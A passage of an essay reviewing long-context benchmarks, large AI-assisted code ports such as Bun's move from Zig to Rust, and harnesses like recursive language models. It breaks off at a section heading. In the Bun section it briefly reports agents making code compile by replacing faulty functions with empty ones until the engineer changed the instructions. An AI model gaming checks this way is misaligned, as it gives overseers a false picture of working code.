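In an aggregation task, the answer depends on many parts of the text. OOLONG is the main current example. For one item, the model might be given thousands of text messages, each with a date and a user number, and have to say whether spam is more common than ordinary messages. The messages aren't labeled, so the model has to judge each one and then count.

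Every message counts toward the answer, but the messages don't refer to each other, so shuffling them wouldn't change it. OOLONG therefore tests whether a model can read a whole text, but tests little of whether it understands how the text fits together. A model can also misjudge some messages and still give the right answer. If 600 of 1,000 messages are spam and it misjudges 5 per cent of each kind, it will still count 590 as spam. With the pump contract, a reader who misses one sentence can get the opposite of the right answer.

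This may be why aggregation holds up better than one might expect. Huang and colleagues average MRCR, OOLONG and GraphWalks into a single "foundational" score. Without MRCR, the average of the other two falls from 88 to 64 per cent for GPT-5.2, and from 87 to 75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, when the range extends from 128,000 to a million tokens. Both falls are much smaller than the models' falls on MRCR. There seem to be no published OOLONG scores for Astra or Fable 5.1.

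A question can also require reading the whole text even when its answer is in one place. In the pump contract, for example, a careful reader has to know that nothing else in two hundred pages changes clause 9 or clause 14 before saying that the Supplier is liable.

Jain and Velingker isolated this requirement with lists of random words. The basic task is to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order among about 26,000. In one variant, the model has to find the longest such run, so it must check every candidate and remember the best so far. Other variants add decoys. The scores below are percentages for each model's high reasoning setting:

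| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sorted run of five words | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest sorted run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find the run that lies within one of 20 lists | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Find the run among eight scattered near-misses | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Find the run with the near-misses clustered around it | 98 | 70 | 64 |

The task with 20 lists depends most on structure. Its decoys are sorted runs that cross from one list into the next, much like an exception that would cover the accident if it belonged to the clause above. With 19 decoys and one correct run, a model that ignored the boundaries between lists and picked a sorted run at random would be right about 5 per cent of the time, and the actual scores are close to that.

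These results don't prove that models ignore boundaries. Across the benchmark, models failed mainly because they ran out of output tokens, so a model may have used them all searching. Tests with near-misses, which are runs with two words swapped, show how much the search matters. Accuracy was almost zero when the near-misses were scattered through the text, but when they were next to the correct run, it was higher than with no near-misses, probably because the cluster helped the models find the right region. The models could tell a sorted run from a near-miss once they were looking at it.

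Raising the output limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens raised GPT-5.4's score on the basic task from 62 to 92 per cent, but its scores on the harder variants stayed well below its basic score at every limit. When Jain and Velingker used shorter words, fitting 60,000 of them into the same number of input tokens, the basic score fell from 92 to 10 per cent. The number of input tokens is evidently a poor measure of how much a model has to search.

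Even the wording of a question can matter. In an easier task, models looked for consecutive words containing particular strings of letters. Only one sequence qualified, but asking for *all* such sequences instead of any one lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 93 to 59 per cent. GPT-5.4's accuracy hardly changed, going from 95 to 93 per cent. Opus 4.6 appeared to improve from 87 to 99 per cent, but only because it had refused to answer some of the questions that asked for any one sequence.

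Random words are an extreme case, and a few lines of code would solve every version of the task. In lists made from the words of real documents, scattered near-misses lowered Opus 4.6's score only from 61 to 49 per cent and didn't change GPT-5.4's score of 36 per cent. All three models also have successors. The scores near zero probably won't last, but the gap between how well models find one thing and how well they rule out everything else may well persist.

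### Judging a whole document

Models can also fail to recognize that something is absent from more ordinary documents. For *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) filled a database with made-up facts and used templates to turn it into documents, so every question had a known answer. Some questions were about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a particular document left out. The correct response to these was that the information wasn't there.

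When given 32,000 tokens of documents, the best of 35 models invented answers to 1.2 per cent of these questions, and other leading models did so for 5 to 7 per cent. The rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, it was above 10 per cent for all 11 models that could process that much text.

Roig also found that a model's family was a better predictor than its size of how often it invented answers. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to about 6 per cent of the questions, while the much larger Qwen3 Coder 480B did so for about 15 per cent. This counts against the idea that size alone is enough, although developers also trained the families differently. Roig tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the strongest current models may invent answers less often.

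LongBench v2 tests broader judgement, with 503 multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, including reports, long dialogues and code. Human experts given 15 minutes per question got 53.7 per cent right, while random guessing would get 25 per cent. Huang and colleagues averaged models' scores on LongBench v2 and AA-LCR, a set of 100 questions that require reasoning across documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, 73.4 per cent, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were within two points.

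Success on artificial tasks doesn't guarantee that a model understands long documents. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, the small model Kimi-Linear had a foundational score of 63.5 per cent, slightly ahead of Kimi-K2.6 at 60.3 per cent. On the whole-document questions, Kimi-Linear scored 29.4 per cent, not far above guessing, and Kimi-K2.6 scored 66.0 per cent. Kimi-K2.6 also writes out its reasoning before answering, which may explain much of the gap.

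NoCha, which Karpinska and colleagues introduced in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), is probably the best-designed test of how well models understand whole novels. Readers of recently published novels wrote pairs of claims that differ only slightly, one true and one false. A model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. Scoring the four versions of the pump contract together follows the same idea. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, got 55.8 per cent. That 2024 score is a poor guide to current models, and the launch documents for Astra and Fable 5.1 don't include NoCha results.

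GDP.pdf, a benchmark from Surge AI, has 100 tasks based on professional PDFs, such as finding a clause in nested exhibits or reconciling figures across quarterly filings. The model receives the PDF itself, which preserves headings and table layouts that plain text can lose. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 met 85.4 per cent of the grading criteria without tools and 85.1 per cent with them, so it seems to have read these documents well without help.

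A model could get this score and still get far fewer than 85 per cent of the tasks entirely right. If each task had ten criteria and the model met each independently with a probability of 0.854, it would get a perfect score on only about a fifth of the tasks. For a contract, meeting nine criteria out of ten may not be enough if the missed one concerns the amendment.

OfficeQA is a benchmark of calculations based on tables in old U.S. Treasury bulletins. Fable 5.1 scored 80.2 per cent on it, and 69.0 per cent on OfficeQA Pro, a harder subset of 133 questions. Anthropic supplied extracted text and let the model run code, so these scores don't measure how well it reads the original pages. The set-up makes a large difference. Claude Mythos 5 scored 67.1 per cent on the harder subset under Anthropic's conditions, while Claude Fable 5, which has the same parameters, scored 57.9 per cent when the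 data company Databricks gave it the pages as images.

### Length and structure in the same score

Few of these tests isolate structure as the four versions of the pump contract do.

| Test | What a longer version adds | Could the answer change if only the relations changed? |
|---|---|---|
| MRCR | More chat to search | Yes, but only through the order of the eight replies |
| GraphWalks | More links | Yes, redirecting one link can be enough |
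| OOLONG | More items to count | Hardly, since the items are independent |
| Sorted runs of words | Nothing, since the length stays about the same | Yes, through word order or list boundaries |
| NoCha | Nothing, since each novel keeps its length | Yes, for claims about the plot |
| LongBench v2 and GDP.pdf | Nothing, since each document keeps its length | For some questions, but the scores don't separate them |

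Huang and colleagues provide the broadest measure of what length costs. If $s_i$ is a model's score at length $\ell_i$, they average over the range from $\ell_0$ to $\ell_n$ by

$$\frac{1}{\ell_n-\ell_0}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(\ell_{i+1}-\ell_i)\,\frac{s_i+s_{i+1}}{2}.$$

The lengths double at each step, so about half the weight in the million-token average falls between 512,000 and a million tokens. Extending the range from 128,000 to a million tokens lowered the overall score by 24.3 per cent on average, with losses ranging from 8.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5 per cent for GLM-4.7.

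The overall score understates the loss because one of its three parts comes from the whole-document questions, which are the same in both ranges. Opus 4.6's other two parts fell by 13 and 12 per cent. But the figures exaggerate the loss for some models, which lost points because the testers cut the middle out of texts too long for their windows.

In recent results, the loss of accuracy on long inputs varies widely by model and task, although people often call it "context rot", as if it were one defect that every model shares. GLM-5 lost 81 per cent of its score on finding evidence for questions but none on learning from examples in the prompt. Astra shows no loss on MRCR up to 512,000 tokens, whereas Mythos 5 still loses accuracy on long graph searches.

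Models that write out their reasoning tended to lose less of their overall score. Eleven of the 15 such models in the study lost less than a quarter of it, while the models that don't write out their reasoning lost 20 to 60 per cent. The comparison was not controlled, since the reasoning models also tended to be newer and stronger.

The oddest results came from the study's code test, which consists of multiple-choice questions about whole repositories and some requests for a patch. Its scores were almost unrelated to retrieval scores, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the models identically. GPT-5.2 scored 88 per cent on retrieval and 41 on code, while Kimi-K2.6 scored 36 and 66. Near-perfect retrieval is therefore little guide to how well a model reads a large program. Code scores also fell less than most others as inputs got longer. Huang and colleagues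 suggest that these tasks depend more on local structure. If so, a steady score may only mean that the relevant code was close together.

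## How well models build and revise large structured works

A model can answer many questions about a large program after reading a few of its files, but to write one it has to keep the files consistent with each other. If one file sends a price in dollars and another treats it as cents, the bill will be wrong even if each file looks fine on its own. In 2026 engineers began using models to rewrite very large programs, and some explained in detail how they did it.

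### Two large ports

Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and that the translation took 11 days and about $165,000 of computation. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

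Sumner first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to expressing each Zig pattern in Rust. Agents then traced every field of every data structure to determine how long its memory had to last, and recorded the answers in a table. After a three-file trial, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated all 1,448 files. Two other copies reviewed each change, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong.

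None of the code worked at first. Sumner had told the agents not to run the compiler while translating, because it was slow. He later reorganised the program into about 100 packages and ran the compiler, which reported about 16,000 errors, roughly one for every fifty lines of the finished program. The agents worked through them package by package. For a time they made code compile by replacing faulty functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed the instructions.

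Next came the tests, which worked on both versions because Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript. On Linux they make about 1.4 million checks. In the two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once all the tests passed on all six platforms, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

The tests still missed 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line added a file to a list and checked the result. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves the whole line out of release builds, so the file was not added. The feature therefore worked in developers' test builds but broke for some users. People make the same mistake when they switch languages, although it is also the kind of error a sceptic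 would expect from a model that copies form without meaning. Nineteen faults is also a small number for a program of about 780,000 lines.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so he had some reason to present the project favourably. The new version is in daily use, however, as Anthropic's own coding tool has run on it since June.

GitHub took a more gradual approach with the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a port to 800,000 lines of Rust that wouldn't have been affordable before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) says the port took about three and a half months, $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of Toub's own time. The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the port. *Github Migrates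 Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) counts 128 pull requests (proposed changes), an average of more than 6,000 lines each. Every new component had to work with the old ones around it, so a mismatch could show up before the next component depended on it.

Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but no human read all 800,000 lines (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). GitHub therefore relied heavily on automated tests, as Sumner did.

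### How much understanding a port requires

Suppose a translator puts the pump contract into French one clause at a time, with a glossary for the defined terms. The contract's structure survives because each piece keeps its place. The French amendment will still replace the French clause 14, and the Supplier will still be liable for the dropped crate, even if the translator never worked out who was liable.

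Much of the Bun port was like this. Sumner wanted the Rust to keep the Zig code's architecture and look as if a program had converted it, so people had already decided how the files should divide up the work. Anthropic (2026) gives similar reasons why ports suit agents: the old code serves as a specification, the tests check the result, and each failure becomes the next item to fix. Engineer's Codex argues that new software is harder because nobody can fully verify it. Tests can't establish whether a feature should exist. Even in a port, agents tend to miss the old program's undocumented behaviour.

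Memory is the part of the Bun port that fits the translator comparison least well. A Zig programmer has to remember to free memory after use, and which function should do so may depend on code in a distant file. Rust makes the programmer settle most of these questions before the program will compile. It is as if French had a verb ending for whoever bears a loss, so that the translator had to work out who was liable before finishing the sentence. The agents had to trace relations across files to do this, and the program they produced works. That is decent evidence of structural understanding in the behavioural sense, although many separate runs shared the work and the compiler rejected many wrong answers. (About 4 per cent of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler checks less.)

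The reviewing agents also found errors that the compiler had accepted. In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection, then immediately freed the connection's memory. The library closes the connection slightly later, so it would have used freed memory. The reviewer saw only the changed lines, so it must have learned in training how the library behaves. Catching this error is impressive, but it is little evidence of whether the model understood Bun as a whole.

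Another port at Anthropic changed the design as well as the language. Mike Krieger turned a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend, following a new design document. To check the result, Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios through both programs and compared the output. Krieger ran the whole migration three times, revising the rules between attempts and discarding the first two results. So models can implement a new architecture, at least when the old program defines correct behaviour and a person can revise the plan.

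Agents also make small changes to large existing programs. In ten months, GitHub's coding agent proposed 878 changes to the main repository of Microsoft's .NET software platform, which has millions of lines of code. The team accepted 535 (61 per cent), which added about 180 lines each on average. The rest may have been wrong, unwanted or unfinished, so their share isn't an error rate. A change of about 180 lines may also depend on only a little of the surrounding code.

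These projects are strong evidence against LeCun's argument about compounding errors, at least for work that software can check. The Bun port used 690 million output tokens. If there were one fatal error per thousand tokens, his formula would give the port practically no chance of success. The agents made thousands of errors, but the compiler and the tests exposed them and the agents fixed them. Miranda's two-state formula predicts this result when recovery is fast.

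These results are less clear evidence against the patterns-only view. Recall can't explain the Bun port, because there was no Rust version of Bun to remember, and counts of neighbouring words wouldn't produce a program that passes a million checks. But a sceptic could say that most of the success comes from familiar translations of small pieces, plus a compiler that reports errors whenever the pieces don't fit.

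The errors from the first attempt could help decide this. Researchers could have models of several sizes port the same program without a compiler, then separate errors visible within one file from errors that depend on other files. If bigger models made fewer single-file errors but just as many cross-file errors, the sceptic would have a good case.

### Legal work without a compiler

Legal work has no equivalent of a compiler to catch errors such as an overlooked amendment. The Legal Agent Benchmark grades an AI agent's work on each legal task against a checklist, with a median of 56 criteria per task. Claude Fable 5.1 met 90.8 per cent of the criteria but met every criterion on only 19.1 per cent of the tasks. Its work on about four in five tasks therefore had something missing or wrong, though some of the faults may be minor.

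The 19.1 per cent is actually far higher than the first figure would suggest. If the model met each criterion independently with a probability of 0.908, its chance of meeting all 56 would be

$$0.908^{56} \approx 0.0045,$$

or about 0.5 per cent. The real figure is about forty times higher, so the failures must cluster, with many on some tasks and none on others.

Short checklists could explain some of this, since by the same arithmetic a task with 17 criteria would get a perfect score 19 per cent of the time. But half the tasks have at least 56 criteria and would almost never get a perfect score. To bring the overall figure up to 19.1 per cent, the other half would need to have only about ten criteria each, which seems unlikely.

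Differences in difficulty between tasks could easily explain the rest, without any assumption about how the model handles a document as a whole. Suppose the model meets 99 per cent of the criteria on a third of the tasks and 87 per cent on the others, and that failures within each task are independent. It would then get a perfect score on 19 per cent of all tasks.

Failures could also cluster because one mistake causes several. If the model overlooks the amendment to the pump contract, it will name the wrong party, recommend the wrong course and draft the wrong letter, failing a criterion each time. Such clustering would be a sign of coherence, because a model that assembled its memo from unrelated pieces might get the liability wrong in one paragraph and right in the next, which would scatter its failures.

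Repeating the same task many times would help to separate these explanations. If failures are independent within a task, the share of perfect attempts should equal the product of the pass rates for each criterion. If the criteria tend to fail in the same attempts, the failures probably share a cause. Even a perfect score is limited evidence, because a memo can meet every checklist item and still contradict itself somewhere that no item covers.

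### The statistics of long stories

For long stories, one approach is to look for statistical traces of how a text is organised. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, measures how often a text reuses its own wording. Take every run of $m$ characters, called a block. For $m=2$, "banana" contains the blocks ba, an, na, an and na. Three of the five are different, so there are two repeats. In general, with $T_m$ blocks of which $K_m$ are different, the number of repeats is

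$$D_m = T_m - K_m.$$

The main measure is an entropy that weights common blocks more heavily than rare ones. If a block $w$ makes up a share $p_w$ of all the blocks of length $m$, then

$$H_2(m) = -\log_2 \sum_w p_w^2.$$

The sum is the chance that two blocks picked at random are the same, so more repetition means lower entropy. After correcting for the text's limited length, Tanaka-Ishii fits the growth of this entropy to $m^\beta$. A higher $\beta$ means that new combinations appear faster as blocks get longer, with less reuse of earlier wording.

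Four OpenAI models each wrote 100 stories. The prompt asked for more than 200,000 tokens in 20 parts, although the older models stopped far short of that. The human texts came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, and matched the stories in length:

| Model | Average length in characters | Average $\beta$, model | Average $\beta$, human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35,000 | 0.347 | 0.414 |
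| GPT-4o mini | 111,000 | 0.424 | 0.406 |
| GPT-5 mini | 347,000 | 0.505 | 0.396 |
| GPT-5 | 601,000 | 0.485 | 0.371 |

With GPT-5's exponent, doubling the block length raises the corrected entropy by about 40 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the human texts. Tanaka-Ishii interprets the difference as a sign that the model's writing returns less often to what the text has already established, possibly because models learn by predicting the next token. On this view, newer models have moved further from human writing even as their sentences have become more fluent.

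The averages differ, but the comparison calls for caution. The human texts vary so much that, if their scores follow a bell curve, about one in seven would score above GPT-5's average. GPT-3.5 Turbo reused wording more than people do, so the models have gone from one side of the human average to the other. The paper describes a steady rise with model size, but $\beta$ is slightly lower for GPT-5 than for GPT-5 mini. A second fit, based on the logarithm of the block length, does show a steady rise. On an older measure, which uses only the longest repeat, GPT-5 is close to the human texts.

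The comparison also mixes several differences. Modern novels might not match the Project Gutenberg texts either, and a hundred stories from one prompt will probably resemble each other. Tanaka-Ishii found broadly similar trends between models in essays and scientific articles, but had no human texts of similar length for comparison.

More seriously, the measure hardly depends on the order of events. It counts blocks wherever they occur, so shuffling a novel's chapters would leave the score almost unchanged. In the paper's example novel, repeats stop at about 60 characters, or roughly ten words. The method therefore detects reused names and phrases, but a contradiction such as a character dying in chapter 3 and being alive in chapter 20 would barely affect the score.

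Testing whether a model's plots are coherent requires readers. Without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the book, they could list what each chapter establishes and mark any later passage that contradicts it. Researchers could also give readers a model's novel with its chapters shuffled. If the readers hardly notice, the chapters probably don't depend on each other much, however consistent the details are.

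## Supplying the structure from outside the model

No copy of Claude had to keep all of Bun in its context window during the port. Sumner's guide, the table of memory lifetimes and the compiler kept track of how the files fitted together, and each copy worked on its own piece. Some researchers think models could read long documents in much the same way, with a program that divides a document into parts the model reads well and then combines the results. Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026), in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, argue that models are already good enough for the next leap in capabilities and that the problem is mostly how people manage them.

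### A contract in a file

The clearest example is a recursive language model. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes placing the prompt in an external environment, where the model can handle it with code. The model can always go back to the original text, whereas many other systems summarise or cut a text that grows too long. A summary of the pump contract could easily leave out the amendment.

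In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the main model sees the question and the length of the text, but not the text itself. It writes Python code to inspect the text, and that code can call fresh copies of the model. Each copy sees only what the code passes to it. The software cuts off printed output after about 20,000 characters, so the main model can't just print the whole document and read it. With the pump contract, a good run might go like this:

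1. The model prints the first few hundred characters and finds a contract with numbered clauses.
2. It searches for "Delivery Loss" and gets hits in clause 2, clause 9, clause 14 and the First Amendment.
3. It sends each passage to a separate copy and asks what the passage defines, whom it makes liable, and which other clauses it limits or replaces.
4. Its code gathers the replies and finds two texts for clause 14, of which the amendment's is the later.
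5. It applies clause 9 with the new clause 14 and answers that the Supplier is liable.

The model could also use these tools badly. Suppose it cuts the contract into 20 slices of ten pages and gives each slice to a separate copy of itself, asking who pays for the dropped crate. The copy with clause 9 answers that the Supplier pays unless clause 14 applies. The copy with the old clause 14 answers that the Supplier doesn't pay. The copy with the amendment can report only that floods are an excuse, and most of the others find nothing relevant. Taking the majority answer wouldn't work, because the correct answer depends on how the passages affect each other.

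If the whole contract goes into one prompt, attention can connect any of its passages, so nobody has to decide in advance which ones belong together. But the prompt then includes irrelevant pages too. A harness can remove those pages, at the risk of separating passages that must be read together. Using one is hardly worth the trouble for a single contract, which fits in one call. It makes more sense for a company with a thousand contracts.

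### From short tasks to long ones

Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit by saying that each call is "locally in-distribution", meaning that the model gets a familiar kind of input it can handle, even when the whole task is new. For example, labelling 20 questions is the same job whether they come from a file of 800 questions or 6,000.

They also give a bound on how much performance can fall on a new task. If $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, then

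$$\text{score on new tasks} \;\ge\; R_{\max} - \epsilon_{\text{train}} - R_{\max}\,\epsilon_H - \epsilon_L.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is how far the system falls short on its training tasks, $\epsilon_H$ is how differently the main model acts on the new tasks, and $\epsilon_L$ is how much the results change when the same program runs on the new text. If the maximum score is 1 and these terms are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05, the score can't fall below 0.8. The bound follows almost directly from the definitions, so it takes experiments to show that a harness keeps these terms small.

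Zhang and colleagues trained a model on short versions of six tasks and tested it on long ones. The scores below are percentages before and after training:

| Task | Length compared with training | Model alone | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 64 times | 0 → 1 | 2 → 88 |
| GraphWalks | 2 to 8 times | 8 → 8 | 30 → 98 |
| LongBench Pro (questions about realistic texts) | 8 times | 30 → 37 | 26 → 40 |
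| OOLONG | 8 times | 32 → 32 | 32 → 60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs (find pairs of matching records) | 4 times | 24 → 28 | 18 → 75 |
| Ada-LEval (pick the best answer from a long list) | 16 times | 28 → 36 | 24 → 46 |

The rows with the most dramatic results are weak evidence about reading. The long MRCR texts had 2 to 4 million tokens, far beyond the 262,000 that the model was built for, so the model alone had almost no chance. Code can also handle most of what MRCR and GraphWalks require. A trained version that could write code but not call copies of itself scored 56 per cent on MRCR and 84 per cent on GraphWalks. In one GraphWalks run, the recursive model found a node's parents with a line or so of string matching and never called a copy.

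OOLONG is a better test of division because labeling each item requires reading it. The trained model scored zero when it had no copies to call. When it had them, it wrote essentially the same program for short and long files. In one pair of runs, it sent questions in batches of 20, making 41 calls for 787 questions and 321 calls for 6,374. Training adjusted the network only on the main model's steps, so most of the gain probably came from learning how to divide the work rather than how to read.

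Following the same plan on a longer text doesn't always work. In another example, Pi, a more conventional coding harness, followed almost the same steps on a short and a long OOLONG file, but scored 1 on the short file and 0 on the long one. In terms of the bound, $\epsilon_H$ was small and $\epsilon_L$ was very large. Some of the strategies Pi learned, such as having helpers read a fixed portion of the data, only work on short files.

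On LongBench Pro, the row most like ordinary reading, the recursive model finished only three points ahead of the model alone.

Besides helping with length, keeping the pieces apart may improve what a model learns. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) argues that a complete written solution exposes the learner to shortcuts that fail on new kinds of problem, and that isolating each step hides those shortcuts. For example, a copy of the model that sees only clause 14 and its replacement can't be misled by how much the rest of the contract resembles a standard form.

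The training transferred only weakly to messier tasks. Training on the short tasks raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 46.1 to 48.5 on eight harder benchmarks. The original model rose from 15.3 to 22.3 but still did no better than it had with the text in its prompt. To get a larger gain, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 propose a program to solve separate examples from each benchmark, then build artificial tasks that the same program would solve. After training on about 9,500 worked examples from these tasks, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 58.5. That's a substantial improvement, but Claude, a stronger model than Qwen, had worked out how to divide the problems.

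### Where harnesses help and where they hurt

*LONGHARNESS BENCH* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared four harnesses with direct reading. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64 per cent on OOLONG directly and between 70 and 86 per cent with a harness. On LongBench v2, which asks broader questions about long texts, it scored 62 per cent directly and between 60 and 68 per cent with a harness. The study used only 50 questions from each benchmark, so the best harness result amounts to eleven more correct answers on OOLONG and three more on LongBench v2, and a difference of three could easily be chance.

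They also wrote four tasks of their own, on which an answer counts only if it is completely right. OpenCode and mini-swe-agent are coding agents that work on text in files, and ReAct here has tools for searching by meaning. These are GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, as percentages:

| Task | Direct reading | Recursive model | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the five people out of 160 who meet every condition | 58 | 44 | 56 | 42 | 32 |
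| Find the 15 memos out of 700 that conflict with the rest | 44 | 92 | 10 | 100 | 6 |
| Trace a computation through 320 shuffled records | 94 | 76 | 96 | 88 | 82 |
| Find the pairs among 200 programs that behave alike | 44 | 2 | 0 | 42 | 52 |

Every harness helped on at least one task and hurt on at least one other. The memo task is the most like a contract, because no memo is wrong by itself. For example, one memo might say that Ms Lee teaches Algebra 101, and another that she teaches on Monday morning. Together they contradict a third memo, which says the Algebra 101 teacher teaches on Friday afternoon. The mini-swe-agent runs collected the facts in a table and combined them with a script, which got every answer right at half the cost of direct reading. ReAct searched for similar memos and rarely completed the chain of facts.

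On the program pairs, the recursive model used its copies to work out what each program was for, then grouped programs with the same purpose. But the test includes many nearly identical programs that behave slightly differently, so each group still held too many candidates. The model spent about ten times as much as direct reading and got 2 per cent right.

Weaker models often gained more, but not always. With its best harness, Qwen3.8-27B went from 0 to 38.5 per cent on average and GLM-5.3 from 9.5 to 42.5, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 60 to 68. Kimi-K2.6 also started at zero but never got above 1.5 per cent, presumably because a model has to be fairly good already to use a harness. A believer in scale could still take the overall pattern as a sign that better models need less help.

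Giving the helpers more tools can matter as well. Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, let a model write a script that launches many helpers, each of which can search files, run code and launch helpers of its own. With GPT-5 throughout, they compared their OOLONG score with published ones:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole text in the prompt | 59.2 |
| Recursive language model | 64.4 |
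| Codex, a coding agent | 71.8 |
| Helpers with their own tools | 81.4 |

The texts ran to 4 million tokens, so the longest couldn't have fitted in the prompt. Lumer and colleagues blame Codex's lower score on its use of simple text patterns to label items that needed reading. Their own system still got worse with length, from 100 per cent on texts of 1,000 tokens to 67 per cent on the longest. One cause they name is that the main model sometimes answered directly and didn't divide the task at all, mostly on longer texts. (Elsewhere they write that every run produced a script, so it's unclear how often this happened.)

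### Questions that resist division

Why do harnesses help so reliably on OOLONG and so unevenly elsewhere? Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, offer a partial answer. Imagine a perfect reader who can judge only a small piece of text at a time, and count how many judgements a question needs as the collection grows. Finding the document that gives a company's founding date takes one look at each of $N$ documents. Finding every contradiction can require comparing every pair:

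$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2} = 4{,}950 \quad \text{for } N = 100.$$

Singhal and colleagues class OOLONG as an easy, one-look task because its items can be judged one at a time. They put eleven other common benchmark tasks in the same class.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately on each of 22 tasks. As length grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, its average score fell from 91 to 79 per cent on the one-look tasks and from 85 to 51 per cent on those that need more comparisons. They also tried a form of attention that processes each document in isolation and lets only the question and answer draw on all of them, rather like a harness inside the network. This barely lowered scores on one-look tasks. On the others it lowered them by 27 per cent even at 2,000 tokens, and the gap between the two versions widened with length unless both already scored close to zero.

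Checking every pair of clauses in a real document takes far fewer model calls than there are pairs. A contract with 300 clauses has 44,850 pairs, but if a model can compare 60 clauses at once, splitting them into ten groups of 30 and comparing two groups per call covers every pair in 45 calls. A collection ten times larger would need 4,950 calls, so the growth eventually becomes a problem. Cross-references help much more, since they identify which pairs matter.

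Sometimes a program can do all the comparing. On OOLONG-Pairs, the model labels each record once, and code then matches the labels. The memo task works the same way once the facts are in a table. A comparison is hard to divide when it requires reading both passages together, because nobody could have known beforehand what to write in the table.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that any computable problem can, in principle, be divided recursively. With $S$ tokens of working space per call, recursion can solve problems that take up to about $e^{O(S)}$ steps, while a standard model would need a context of that exponential size. But the proof doesn't show that a trained model will find the right division, or that anyone could afford the calls.

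### Section trees, indexes and notes

A less ambitious approach is to let the model read as usual but give it a map. Ma and colleagues did this with section trees, testing four sets of long documents that they made by joining shorter ones. One experiment put the whole text in the prompt, with or without the tree in front of it. In another, the model fetched passages itself, either by keyword search or by choosing sections from the tree. The figures are average accuracy or a similar score, as percentages:

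| Documents | Whole text | Whole text and tree | Keyword search | Sections chosen from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City project reports | 59 | 78 | 57 | 72 |
| Contracts | 71 | 70 | 45 | 75 |
| Financial reports | 64 | 71 | 63 | 71 |
| Research papers | 77 | 77 | 53 | 76 |

When the whole text was in the prompt, the tree made no real difference for contracts or papers. Ma and colleagues suspect that the model could already infer the hierarchy from the full text. If so, this is modest evidence that models recover section structure without help, although the questions may not have depended much on that structure. The tree was far more useful for choosing what to read. On contracts, it gave 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 45 per cent for keyword search, at about a ninth of the total cost of reading everything.

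On the city reports, where answers had to combine several sections, the model did worse when it chose sections and checked each in isolation than when it read everything with the tree. A bad tree also reduced accuracy, which averaged 54 per cent when the tree nested every heading under the previous one, compared with 73 per cent for trees that Ma and colleagues' program built from fonts and numbering.

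Discourse trees, which link sentences by relations such as contrast and elaboration, have given smaller gains. *Beyond Chunking* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used them to pick 400 words from each text for GPT-4.1-mini. Accuracy on one set of reading questions was 71.1 per cent with ordinary chunks and 73.5 with the discourse tree. A tree built by repeatedly splitting the text in half, with the same summaries and search method, reached 72.0, so only about 1.5 points of the gain came from the discourse relations.

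A model can also build the structure itself. In *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* (Pham, 2026), GPT-5 reads a screenplay, proposes categories such as characters and events, and fills in linked pages for each. Answering from this index got 55.9 per cent of 295 questions right, compared with 52.9 per cent for the full script and 57.3 per cent for DocETL, a system that reads the script in pieces for every question. Those gaps amount to only nine and four questions, respectively. The index's main advantage is that later questions take little computation, because the model has already done most of the reading.

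In *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (Mitra and Ulukus, 2026), each fresh call leaves notes and tables for the next one to check. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 41 to 52 per cent on LongBench v2 and from 14 to 38 per cent on a version of OOLONG with real transcripts. The chain cost about two and a half times as much on average, and Mitra and Ulukus didn't test a single call with the same budget.

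### Whether help counts as understanding

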